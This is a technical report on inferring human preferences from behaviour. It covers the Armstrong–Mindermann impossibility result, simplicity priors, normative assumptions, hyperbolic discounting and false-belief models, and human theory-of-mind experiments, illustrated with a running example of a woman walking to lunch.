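Varied environments can exclude the degenerate pair that explains her behaviour by a reward for "doing what she does", if the observer assumes that the reward for turning left at a corner doesn't depend on which streets are open elsewhere. If she turns left there in one town and right in another, no fixed reward of this kind can explain both turns. This assumption doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward or the negated version of the sensible pair.

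The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in 2015 without proving a theorem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The observer had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" goal inference problem because it leaves out every practical difficulty, but he considered it wide open.

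Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table's predictions are already perfect. An assistant that relied on the table could only imitate the person. To do better than the person, the assistant has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano wrote that the error model, which identifies those mistakes, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

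Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, and Google Maps' route recommendations are an example. But no simple error model comes close to describing how people design a city or run a company. Christiano didn't expect cognitive science to solve this problem either. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, and few people would want an assistant to maximise that for them.

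An observer might be able to avoid listing a person's errors by asking what the person would choose with more information and more time to think, provided that reflection corrects mistakes without changing preferences.

### What a wrong explanation can cost

An assistant that has to act on the woman's behalf cannot simply stay undecided. Its regret is the value it loses by following policy π when the true reward is R:

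Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever the assistant does, under some reward function its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Suppose the café is worth 10 to her, doughnuts 6 and no lunch 0, but the assistant cannot tell this reward from its negation. If it gets her doughnuts, it loses 4 under this reward and 6 under the negated one, where no lunch would have been best. If it gets her to the café, it loses 0 or 10. The two losses always add up to 10, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so one of them is at least 5. The most cautious assistant would toss a coin between the café and no lunch, and lose 5 on average whichever reward is right.

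This worst case shows that behaviour cannot rule out a large loss, but it doesn't show how likely one is. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft thought that this part added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, and advised them to emphasise their second result, which concerns simplicity.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory and general relativity make identical predictions, so no observation will ever change their relative probability, and the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

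The choice between two rewards matters because an assistant will act on it. A comment beneath the post describes an assistant that watches someone drink coffee and avoid heroin. The assistant might conclude that the person would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. It might also conclude that the person wants heroin and has avoided it so far only by mistake, since people who try heroin go on to seek it. With suitable planners, both conclusions fit everything the person does.

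To find out whether simplicity would pick the right pair, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only one more instruction to become a program for the policy. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair is also cheap. The planner that ignores its reward consists of the policy itself, with a zero for the reward. The reward for doing what she does needs a routine that compares an action with the policy, and its planner needs a loop that finds the largest number. If these conversions together add at most c bits, then

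K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest one. Each degenerate pair is therefore within c bits of the minimum. Negating both halves of a pair takes two minus signs, so a pair and its negated twin also differ by at most c.

The size of c depends on the programming language. If a language represents the true pair with a single symbol and every other pair with a very long string, the true pair is easily the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which c is "intuitively low enough", and they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Their restriction seems fair, since anyone who designed a language to favour the true pair would already have to know which pair was true.

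Under the usual simplicity prior, however, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if c is 100, a degenerate pair "within c bits" of the simplest could still be 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. A referee made a related complaint that the draft gave no upper limit for c. To show that a preference for simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones.

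### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

In Armstrong and Mindermann's published paper, this last premise is a conjecture with informal support. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy gives what each person pays. A sensible pair must also specify how far each price is from what the person would have paid without the bias, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do the same for every other bias in every state.

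Judgements about what is rational also vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to puzzles about gambles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument, and the order of survey questions affects what people say they value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any particular sensible pair of reward and biases contains information about whoever judges it sensible, in addition to the information in the policy.

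None of this quite establishes the conjecture. A person's policy is very complicated, and the shortest way to describe it might be to run the true planner on the true reward. The program for each degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a little extra, so the true pair would be simpler. The argument also seems to imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, which few physicists would accept. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and this division also has a degenerate alternative, with an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that happens.

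Whether the objection succeeds probably depends on how the agent works. The artificial agents that Shah and colleagues built each have a planner and a table of rewards as separate pieces of code. Over enough different towns, that code is likely to be the shortest description of what they do. We have little reason to expect a human brain to divide so neatly. Its shortest description may have many interacting parts, and someone would have to decide which of them count as wants. For people, then, the conjecture is plausible but unproven. The negated twin is a problem even for the artificial agents, because its description is only two minus signs longer than the true one.

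Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that also penalises slow programs. The planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy, so it incurs no extra penalty. The maximiser of "doing what she does" looks slower, because it runs the policy once for each available action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can skip the repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, but an observer could get round this by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

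### Excluding absurd planners

When Armstrong put the argument to an online forum in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, readers asked why such planners should be allowed at all, since nobody seriously believes that the woman is trying to have the worst possible lunch. One reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich, although stabbing oneself was also an option. The reader argued that any reward that ranks the stabbing above the sandwich, or equal to it, is surely wrong, so this single observation rules out the negated and the empty rewards.

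Armstrong replied that excluding a particular reward takes at most one bit of information, and that many other wrong rewards simpler than the true one would remain. To exclude them all, the observer would have to add so much information that it would amount to writing in the true reward by hand. The reader answered that one such test removes a large share of the harmful rewards. They disagreed about how many tests an assistant would need before it was safe, and neither had a way to calculate that number.

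Another reader proposed a more general test, which is that the agent should be competent. It should do much better than chance by the standard of its own reward, and its planner should run quickly. The zero reward fails the competence test because every policy does equally well under it, and the minimisers fail because they do worse than chance. But the reward for doing what she does passes perfectly. A strict competence test therefore favours explanations in which the agent makes no mistakes, so the observer treats every bias as a preference. Also requiring the reward to be simple would count against the reward for doing what she does, but the reader conceded that combining the two requirements tends to find simple intermediate goals instead of what the agent ultimately wants.

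A joint prior over planners and rewards can combine assumptions about competence and simplicity with anything else the observer believes about people. It excludes the degenerate pairs if it gives them low probability. The prior is as accurate as the beliefs it is built from. Shah and colleagues, for instance, assume either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks.

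### Speech, regret and the brain

When a smoker says "I wish I could stop", the statement is itself an action and part of the smoker's complete policy, so it doesn't settle whether the smoking reflects the smoker's reward or a bias. A reward function for doing what the smoker does gives one point for lighting the cigarette and another for complaining about it. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends this point to everything people have written about themselves, including all of psychology. A listener can interpret a dishonest politician's speech as an action taken for a purpose rather than as a literal statement, and an observer without further assumptions could interpret all speech this way.

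People's statements about their wishes become very informative once the observer assumes that they are at least roughly sincere. Smokers' search for self-control devices also needs an assumption to be informative. Gruber and Köszegi could use it as evidence because they were comparing only two models of smokers. If the observer allows every planner, the search is more behaviour, which cannot by itself separate reward from bias.

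Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preferences are the same in both, the difference must come from bias. The observer then needs fewer assumptions, though Martin notes that some labelling of biases would still be necessary. A gap between action and approval shows that at least one of them is distorted, but not which one. Approval could be distorted because people may approve of things to look good.

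Brain data can distinguish agents that behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites. If brain data showed that her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and does not read Bob's manner, an observer would conclude that she wants the money.

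That conclusion requires the observer to know what each step in the procedure represents. Variable names in a program are a hint, but a brain has no labels. In another of Armstrong's examples, even full knowledge of the mechanism may not be enough. A machine's entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch might override the machine's preference for the first button, free it to pursue a preference for the second, or change which button it prefers. In a human, the corresponding events might be coercive brain surgery, release from a tiresome obligation, and a change of taste.

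### Normative assumptions

To separate reward from bias, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations. They compare the problem with David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be. With a normative assumption, the observer can decide which actions count as mistakes, and so what the agent ought to have done given its own aims.

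Armstrong gives several examples of normative assumptions: that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook courses of action they have never seen before. Familiar modelling choices are also normative assumptions, including Boltzmann rationality and Rust's judgement that a maintenance manager with twenty years of experience was keeping costs down.

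Armstrong's post *Three anchorings* shows how much the distinction between bias and preference depends on these assumptions. In each of three cases, people pay different prices for chocolates because one detail differs. In the first, the detail is a number that the buyers have just heard, and almost everyone would call its influence a bias. In the second, one seller is polite and the other is rude. People will probably disagree about whether this is a bias, since the chocolates are the same but buyers may reasonably care how they are treated. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and nobody would call the price difference a bias. The data have the same form in all three cases, so we can separate bias from preference only by judging which details ought to matter.

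People constantly judge one another's preferences and biases, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. An observer could try to borrow these assumptions, starting from a few labelled examples of biases and preferences.

Armstrong describes two possible outcomes. In the hopeful one, the labelled examples give a learning system a rough idea of what a preference is, which it can then improve by reading psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. In the other, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples do not separate them. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The system would then sort the labelled cases correctly but misclassify new ones,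 and greater intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves would be unclear. The theorem is compatible with either outcome, and how many labelled examples a system would need is an empirical question.

### An agent with unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's reward and can rely on the agent to maximise it may be unable to predict what the agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system that maximises a reward the observer can see. The observer does not know the system's world model (its beliefs about what causes what), and can assume only that the system is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

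In the running example, the system chooses between treatments A and B to maximise the number of patients who recover. Two fifths of patients have good blood pressure. All of these recover with A, and half recover with B. A second drug now gives every patient good blood pressure. For the original two fifths, A is better by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other three fifths respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. The system may believe that all of them would recover with A and none with B, or the reverse. Its estimate of A's advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

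Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the data. For example, if nine patients in ten had good blood pressure and the recovery rates among them were the same, A's advantage would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and the system would certainly choose A. Watching the system in more environments also narrows the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The observer can also never tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group.

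These ranges widen under weaker assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the observed environment can be slightly wrong, the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a private stand-in for recovery. If the stand-in counts at least 90 per cent of recoveries as successes, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to recovery, the lower limit is −1, the same as with no data.

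## Inferring preferences together with impatience and false beliefs

An observer who allows every possible planner can learn nothing about the woman's reward from her walks. Evans and colleagues allow only a small family of planners. An agent in this family makes random errors, may discount the future inconsistently, may or may not foresee this inconsistency, and may hold false beliefs. The observer infers all of this together with the reward. Choosing this family is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it makes even a single interrupted walk informative.

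### What an interrupted walk implies

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. A reward loses most of its value over the first few steps of delay and little over later ones. In an example from a talk by Evans and colleagues about their work, someone prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven, but a week later takes the $70 at once instead of waiting another day for the $80. With k = 1, the $80 is at first worth 8.9 and the $70 is worth 8.75, but after a week the $70 is worth 70 and the $80 only 40.

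Now let k = 1 for the woman looking for lunch, and suppose she makes no random errors. Doughnuts are worth 10 to her and the café is worth an unknown amount v. The doughnut shop is four blocks from her starting point, and the café is two blocks past the shop. If she sets out for the café, then v/7 is greater than 10/5, so v is above 14. If she then stops at the door of the doughnut shop, v/3 is less than 10, so v is below 30. The observer can conclude that she values the café between 1.4 and 3 times as much as doughnuts, despite having seen her eat only doughnuts.

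Exponential discounting cannot produce this walk, because setting out for the café requires γ⁶v > 10γ⁴, which simplifies to γ²v > 10, while stopping at the door requires γ²v < 10. The same cancellation happens for any pair of rewards, because under exponential discounting only the time between them matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property. With any other discount function, an agent can reverse some of its preferences as time passes.

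The lower limit of 14 requires evidence that she was heading for the café, since the route there passes the doughnut shop anyway. The map that Evans and colleagues used provides it, because it has a second branch of the doughnut chain slightly nearer to the start, where someone who wanted doughnuts all along would have gone. If that branch is three blocks away, she would skip it only if v/7 > 10/4, which raises the lower limit to 17.5.

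Both limits also depend on k. With k = 0.1, they are 11.4 and 12 instead of the original 14 and 30. An observer who does not know k can therefore explain the same walk by a weaker bias and a less attractive café, however often the agent repeats it.

Evans and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. A doughnut could be worth 10 when she eats it and −5 afterwards. With k = 1, its discounted value is 10 − 5/2 = 7.5 at the door and 10/5 − 5/6, or about 1.2, from four blocks away, so it is more than six times as high at the door. Without the delayed −5, it would be only five times as high. The delayed reward thus lets the model represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

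### Planning with and without foresight

An agent's discount function does not fully determine what she will do, because her plan also depends on what she expects to choose later. A naive agent expects her preferences to stay the same, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that they will change.

Evans and colleagues write both planners as a pair of equations that refer to each other. In this report's notation, d is the number of steps until the agent would take an action, and EU is the action's expected discounted reward, including everything that follows:

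P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

The expectation is over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The two planners differ only in how they predict that action:

naive: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, d + 1)

sophisticated: a′ is drawn from P(a′ | s′, 0).

When the agent actually acts, d is 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts her own choices correctly.

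Suppose v = 20, with k = 1 and no errors. At the starting point, four blocks from the shop, the doughnuts are worth 10/5 = 2 and the café is worth 20/7 ≈ 2.9. The naive woman expects to compare these same values at the shop door, so she expects to walk on. The sophisticated woman knows that at the door she will compare 10 with 20/3 ≈ 6.7 and stop. The direct route is therefore worth only 2 to her, because it leads to doughnuts. If a longer route of eight blocks reaches the café without passing the shop, it is worth 20/9 ≈ 2.2, so she takes it.

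The detour also gives the observer a lower and an upper limit on v. The agent prefers it to doughnuts only if v/9 > 2, so v is above 18. If v were above 30, she would know she could resist the doughnuts and would take the route that is two blocks shorter. The café is therefore worth between 18 and 30. An agent with exponential discounting has no reason to take a longer route to the same meal, unless something else along the way attracts her.

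If the longer route did not exist, a sophisticated woman with v = 20 would give up on the café and go straight to the nearest doughnuts. An observer could not then distinguish her from someone who simply prefers doughnuts. To detect her foresight, the observer needs to see her where she can avoid temptation.

Skalse and Abate describe a situation in which foresight changes behaviour without any detour. Joining a gym costs 1, exercising a step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive agent joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. Their resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so it joins and exercises.

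An observer who knew these rewards could identify the planner from one visit. If the rewards are unknown, other explanations are possible. For example, someone who joins but never exercises may enjoy owning the membership card.

### Adding beliefs

The agent's beliefs are a probability p(s) for each state that the world might be in, such as "the noodle shop is open". When she observes something, o, she updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

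p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s).

Her expected reward is then an average over the states she considers possible. The calculation includes future observations, so she can plan to check whether a restaurant is open and go elsewhere if it is not.

This gives the observer a new explanation for the detour. Suppose the longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed today. The woman may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and continued to the café. Going that way costs her 1 point, say, and noodles are worth n if she can get them. The trip is worthwhile if

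p(open) × (n − v) > 1.

If she likes noodles 2 points more than the café, she must think the probability that the shop is open is above one half. If she likes them 10 points more, a probability just above one tenth is enough. The detour therefore limits which combinations of belief and preference she could have, but doesn't determine either one. Similarly, in Evans and colleagues' model, the detour is most probable when the agent likes noodles a lot if she is confident that the shop is open, but her taste for noodles has no effect on that probability if she believes it is closed.

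The observer combines all of these unknowns in one posterior distribution:

P(p, r, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | p, r, Y, k, β) × prior.

Y is the agent's type, which can be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Evans and colleagues give the other quantities independent uniform priors over limited ranges. The observer keeps the reward and planner the same across all trajectories by the same agent.

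They wrote each agent as a short program in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, and approximated each continuous quantity by a grid of values. They then computed the probability of the observed walk for every combination of values. The grid is the only approximation in this method, but the method only works for small problems. Ten unknown quantities with five values each give almost ten million combinations.

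Under the model, the walk that ends at the doughnut shop has two main explanations, a naive agent or a lot of random error. No value of k, the strength of the discounting, explains the detour well if the café's value v is low, since the agent would then have gone straight to the doughnuts. The best explanations balance v against k. Separate estimates of v and k would hide this relationship, so the observer should keep the joint distribution.

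### Two meals of doughnuts and one at the café

In Evans and colleagues' example with three trajectories, the inferred preference depends heavily on the choice of planner. The agent eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as random error. Because it infers so much error, its predictions about future choices are also vague. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

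A probability of 0.59 corresponds to odds of only about 1.4 to 1. It also depends on how likely the observer assumes random errors to be. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of large errors, the probability of a preference for the café rose, because the detour became harder to explain as an accident.

Fifty people saw the same three episodes, and 27 of them (54 per cent) judged that the agent preferred the café. The paper reports a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 people. The 95 per cent interval is closer to 14 points either way, which is too wide to show that most people would favour the café. The result does show that many people look beyond the number of visits, since anyone who only counted meals would have chosen doughnuts.

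### Temptation or ignorance

In two other experiments, people explained a single walk, either the one that ended at the doughnut shop or the one with the detour. The 120 participants in Experiment 1 had already seen two episodes that suggested the agent preferred the café, and they knew the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations drawn from the most common answers in a pilot study. The highest-rated explanation for the walk that ended at the doughnut shop was that the doughnuts had tempted the agent. For the detour, it was that the agent was avoiding temptation. Explanations based on a wish for variety or a liking for doughnuts or long walks scored lower.

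In Experiment 2, participants saw no earlier episodes and were not told that the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the interrupted walk and 40 for the detour. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now came up more often than temptation. One participant suggested the agent had not known about the closer doughnut shop. Another thought the agent had been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model also ranked false belief and preference above temptation for both walks.

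The model gives temptation a low score because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of rewards. In the simplified case, the café must be worth between 1.4 and 3 times as much as the doughnuts. If each meal is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, this happens in about 19 per cent of cases. Someone who doesn't know about the nearer branch needs only to like doughnuts more than the café, which happens in half of cases. Ignorance therefore makes the walk more probable on average, although temptation can explain it perfectly for some rewards.

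These scores measure how probable the walk is if a given explanation is true. They leave out how common temptation and ignorance are. If people in this town often give in to temptation but rarely overlook a shop, an observer should adjust the scores to reflect that, which could reverse the ranking.

Experiment 1 ruled out the main alternatives to temptation by telling participants that the agent was well informed and showing that it had gone to the café before. An observer without this information could watch the agent again after it has walked past the nearer branch or seen that the noodle shop is closed. If the agent then behaves the same way, temptation could still explain its behaviour, but ignorance of the branch or the closure could not.

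All three experiments compare the model with people's judgments. The agent was a path drawn on a map, so it had no true preference against which to check the model's or the participants' answers. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at judging preferences in simple, familiar settings, and list finding a better standard as a priority for further work. If people make systematic mistakes about one another, a model that matches their judgments will repeat those mistakes.

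### How people infer beliefs and desires

The figures in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 experiments could see the whole maze, so observers had to infer only their goals. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues had observers infer beliefs as well. In their main example, a student wants lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The trucks have only two parking spots on campus. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the building, sees the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one.

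Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck was in the scene. The student walked past the Korean truck, which showed that they hoped to find something better, and then left the Lebanese truck, which showed that Lebanese food was not what they were hoping for. That leaves Mexican food, and the walk suggests that the student had thought the Mexican truck was probably there. Each step of this inference assumes that the student doesn't walk further than necessary.

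Baker and colleagues' model infers desires and beliefs together by assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent that receives a small penalty for each step and updates its beliefs from what it can see. Across 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the agent always knows the truth had correlations of 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so leaving out false beliefs also made the inferences about desires less like people's. A version without the step penalty had correlations of 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

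The result for beliefs has a rival explanation. A formula based only on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, roughly matched the full model in predicting judgments of beliefs, with a correlation of 0.77. It did worse on desires, at 0.62, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, so it missed finer differences between scenarios.

People can also learn about the world by watching an informed agent. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew which food carts the agent preferred but could not see where the carts were. They inferred the locations from the agent's route. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula.

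*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a step-by-step method for a similar calculation. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state and gives each a prior weight. After every move, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability of that move under that combination, then simulates the resulting state. The method assumes that the agent knows the true state, so inferring the agent's beliefs is the same task as inferring the hidden facts.

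*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studied preferences alone, but with a wider range of choices. 43 students each received 47 cards showing which of several bags of sweets someone had chosen. They ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for sweet X. Taking a bag with only X over a bag with four other sweets is strong evidence. Taking a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with a single sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would do so. The order predicted by inverting a Boltzmann model with Bayes' rule had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average order.

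Bayes' rule divides the probability that someone who likes X would make the choice by the overall probability of the choice. When Jern and colleagues used only the first probability, the rank correlation fell to −0.51. People evidently consider whether someone would have made the same choice anyway.

The results were less clear when another 42 students judged tolerance for shock X from cards showing choices between sets of electric shocks. The model's rank correlation was still 0.90, but for 21 of the 39 participants analyzed, a single feature of the choice, such as the number of rejected shocks, predicted the order better than the model did. The best feature differed between participants. Some people may use shortcuts that resemble inverse planning only on average.

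Children seem to reason about preferences in a similar way. In 2014, *The Child as Econometrician* showed that a choice model from economics could explain the results of three earlier papers on how children learn what other people like. The model assumes that children expect people to choose whatever they value most.

Baker and colleagues warn that this expectation may be wrong in some settings. People probably walk to food efficiently, so an observer who assumes efficiency will usually be right about food trucks. But the same observer may apply the assumption to gambles or savings, where people plan much less well. Five of the 78 scenarios that Baker and colleagues generated made no sense for a rational agent, and they left these out of the analysis. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence of how people explain biased behaviour. Experiment 1 by Evans and colleagues is better evidence,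 since its participants readily chose temptation as an explanation.

### Being wrong about what actions do

So far the woman has been wrong only about facts such as which shops are open. An agent can also be wrong about the transition probabilities T. For example, a new driver may brake late because he thinks the car stops faster than it does. An observer who assumes the driver knows the car would see this as a taste for risk. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) addresses the problem of inferring an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its behaviour.

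For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the observer can replace T in the soft Bellman equation with an unknown function T̂, which represents what the agent believes. The true T still determines what happens after each action, but the agent's choices depend on T̂, so actions that look foolish under T may be nearly optimal under T̂. The observer solves the equation for each candidate T̂ and looks for the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

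Suppose the woman can take a shortcut through a park whose far gate is sometimes locked. Getting through is worth 10, finding the gate locked is worth 0, and the safe route is worth 6. She takes the shortcut 88 per cent of the time, and β = 1. The logarithm of the odds is about 2, so if q is her estimate of the chance that the gate is open,

10q − 6 = 2, and q = 0.8.

If the gate is open only half the time and she never learns this, she overestimates the probability that it is open by 0.3. But the observer could calculate q only by knowing the rewards. If the value of getting through is unknown, a correct belief of 0.5 combined with a reward of 16 explains her choices just as well.

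An observer therefore needs some tasks in which the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a case from professional tennis, in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred how servers believe serve direction affects their chance of winning a game. The reward was easy to specify as 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues also restricted the form the beliefs could take.

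Without such restrictions, there are far too many unknowns. In the town with 100 corners, the woman's policy provides 300 independent numbers, but her beliefs about where each move could lead, if they can take any form, involve about 40,000 probabilities. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct. The observer can then estimate T from the recorded results of actions and use it for the agent's beliefs as well. This makes the reward much easier to infer, but it rules out mistaken beliefs.

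### Which observations reveal how an agent discounts

Economists have also often assumed a value for the discount factor. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that data can identify it if the agent has rational expectations and the reward satisfies certain restrictions.

A small example shows how a restriction on the reward can help. Suppose someone sets up a dessert stand past the doughnut shop and moves it from day to day. The dessert is worth the same to the woman wherever the stand is, and once she leaves the shop door she cannot turn back or skip the stand. Let D(n) be the weight she gives to a reward n steps away, and w the value of the dessert. The stand raises the log odds that she walks on by

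β × D(n) × w.

The observer knows neither β nor w, but both cancel when the observer compares two positions of the stand. Moving the stand from one block away to two gives the ratio D(2)/D(1), and moving it from two to three gives D(3)/D(2). Under exponential discounting, both ratios equal γ. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, they are 0.67 and 0.75. With enough walks at each distance, the observer can tell the two kinds of discounting apart and estimate k.

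If the dessert goes stale on the way to the farther positions, the method fails because the observer will mistake a change in reward for discounting. The method must therefore assume that the dessert is always equally good, which the observer cannot confirm from the woman's choices.

These walks do not show whether she is naive or sophisticated, because she has no later choice to foresee. To tell, the observer needs to see her choose between routes with and without a temptation, or decide whether to pay for a commitment. Smokers who look for self-control devices provide the second kind of evidence.

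Even an observer who knows the discount function and whether the agent is naive or sophisticated cannot determine the reward completely. Skalse and Abate prove this for Boltzmann-rational versions of both planners, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The remaining ambiguity is a version of potential shaping. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy exactly when their action values differ by a function of the state alone:

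Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s).

Here Q is the value that the naive or sophisticated agent assigns to an action. With exponential discounting, the observer can write the altered reward in one line. With other discount functions, the observer usually has to work backwards from the end of the episode, because the weight of a later reward depends on when the agent considers it.

This ambiguity does more harm when the agent is impatient. Suppose the woman has k = 1 and is at the doughnut shop, where doughnuts are worth 10, and the café two blocks away is worth 20. Walking on is worth 20/3 ≈ 6.7 to her, so she usually stops. An assistant that plans for her with γ = 0.9 would value the café at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 and guide her past the shop.

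Now change the reward so that she gains 10 by walking on from the shop and loses 20 at the next corner, whatever she does there. Because the loss is one step away, she counts it as 20/2 = 10, which cancels the gain, and she behaves as before. The patient assistant counts the loss as 18, so walking on is now worth 10 − 18 + 16.2 = 8.2, and the assistant recommends the doughnuts. If the observer has also recorded choices from earlier in the walk, further changes to the reward at earlier corners can keep those choices the same.

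Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in nearly every environment of this kind. The proof requires only that the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some later state, and that the agent and the assistant weight a reward one step away differently. For any true reward, some other reward then produces the same behaviour in the impatient agent but a different best plan for the patient assistant. Even with unlimited observations of the same environment, the assistant cannot determine which plan is right.

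Changing the environment can distinguish the two rewards in the example. If a footbridge takes the woman from the shop to the café in one step, crossing is worth 20/2 = 10 under the original reward. That equals the value of the doughnuts, so she crosses half the time. Under the altered reward, she also gains 10 by walking on and no longer passes the corner where she would lose 20, so she crosses almost every time. But Cao and colleagues' general result about observing an agent in two environments assumes exponential discounting, so it does not guarantee that a second environment will distinguish between possible rewards for a hyperbolic agent.

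## Inferring limits on attention and planning effort

Evans and colleagues modelled agents that can be impatient or misinformed but that think their plans through to the end. People usually leave most of their surroundings out of their plans, and they often start acting before they finish planning.

Suppose the woman walks the long way to the café, although an arcade leads straight there from her street. A random error would vary from day to day, while a false belief that the arcade is locked would last until she learned the truth. But she may also know the arcade is open and not have thought of it, in which case she is more likely to think of it when more depends on it, such as when she is late. Or she may have planned only as far as the next corner, while the benefit of the arcade comes later. Whether she takes it would then depend on how many moves ahead she has to look to see that benefit,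 and a better lunch would not make her look further.

### Choosing what to notice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans perfectly for a simplified road. The simplified picture, called a construal, is a set C of some of the objects on the road. The driver follows the policy π_C, which would be optimal if nothing else were there. Following earlier work by Ho and colleagues, they assume that the driver tends to choose construals that lead to good driving and contain few objects:

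VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|.

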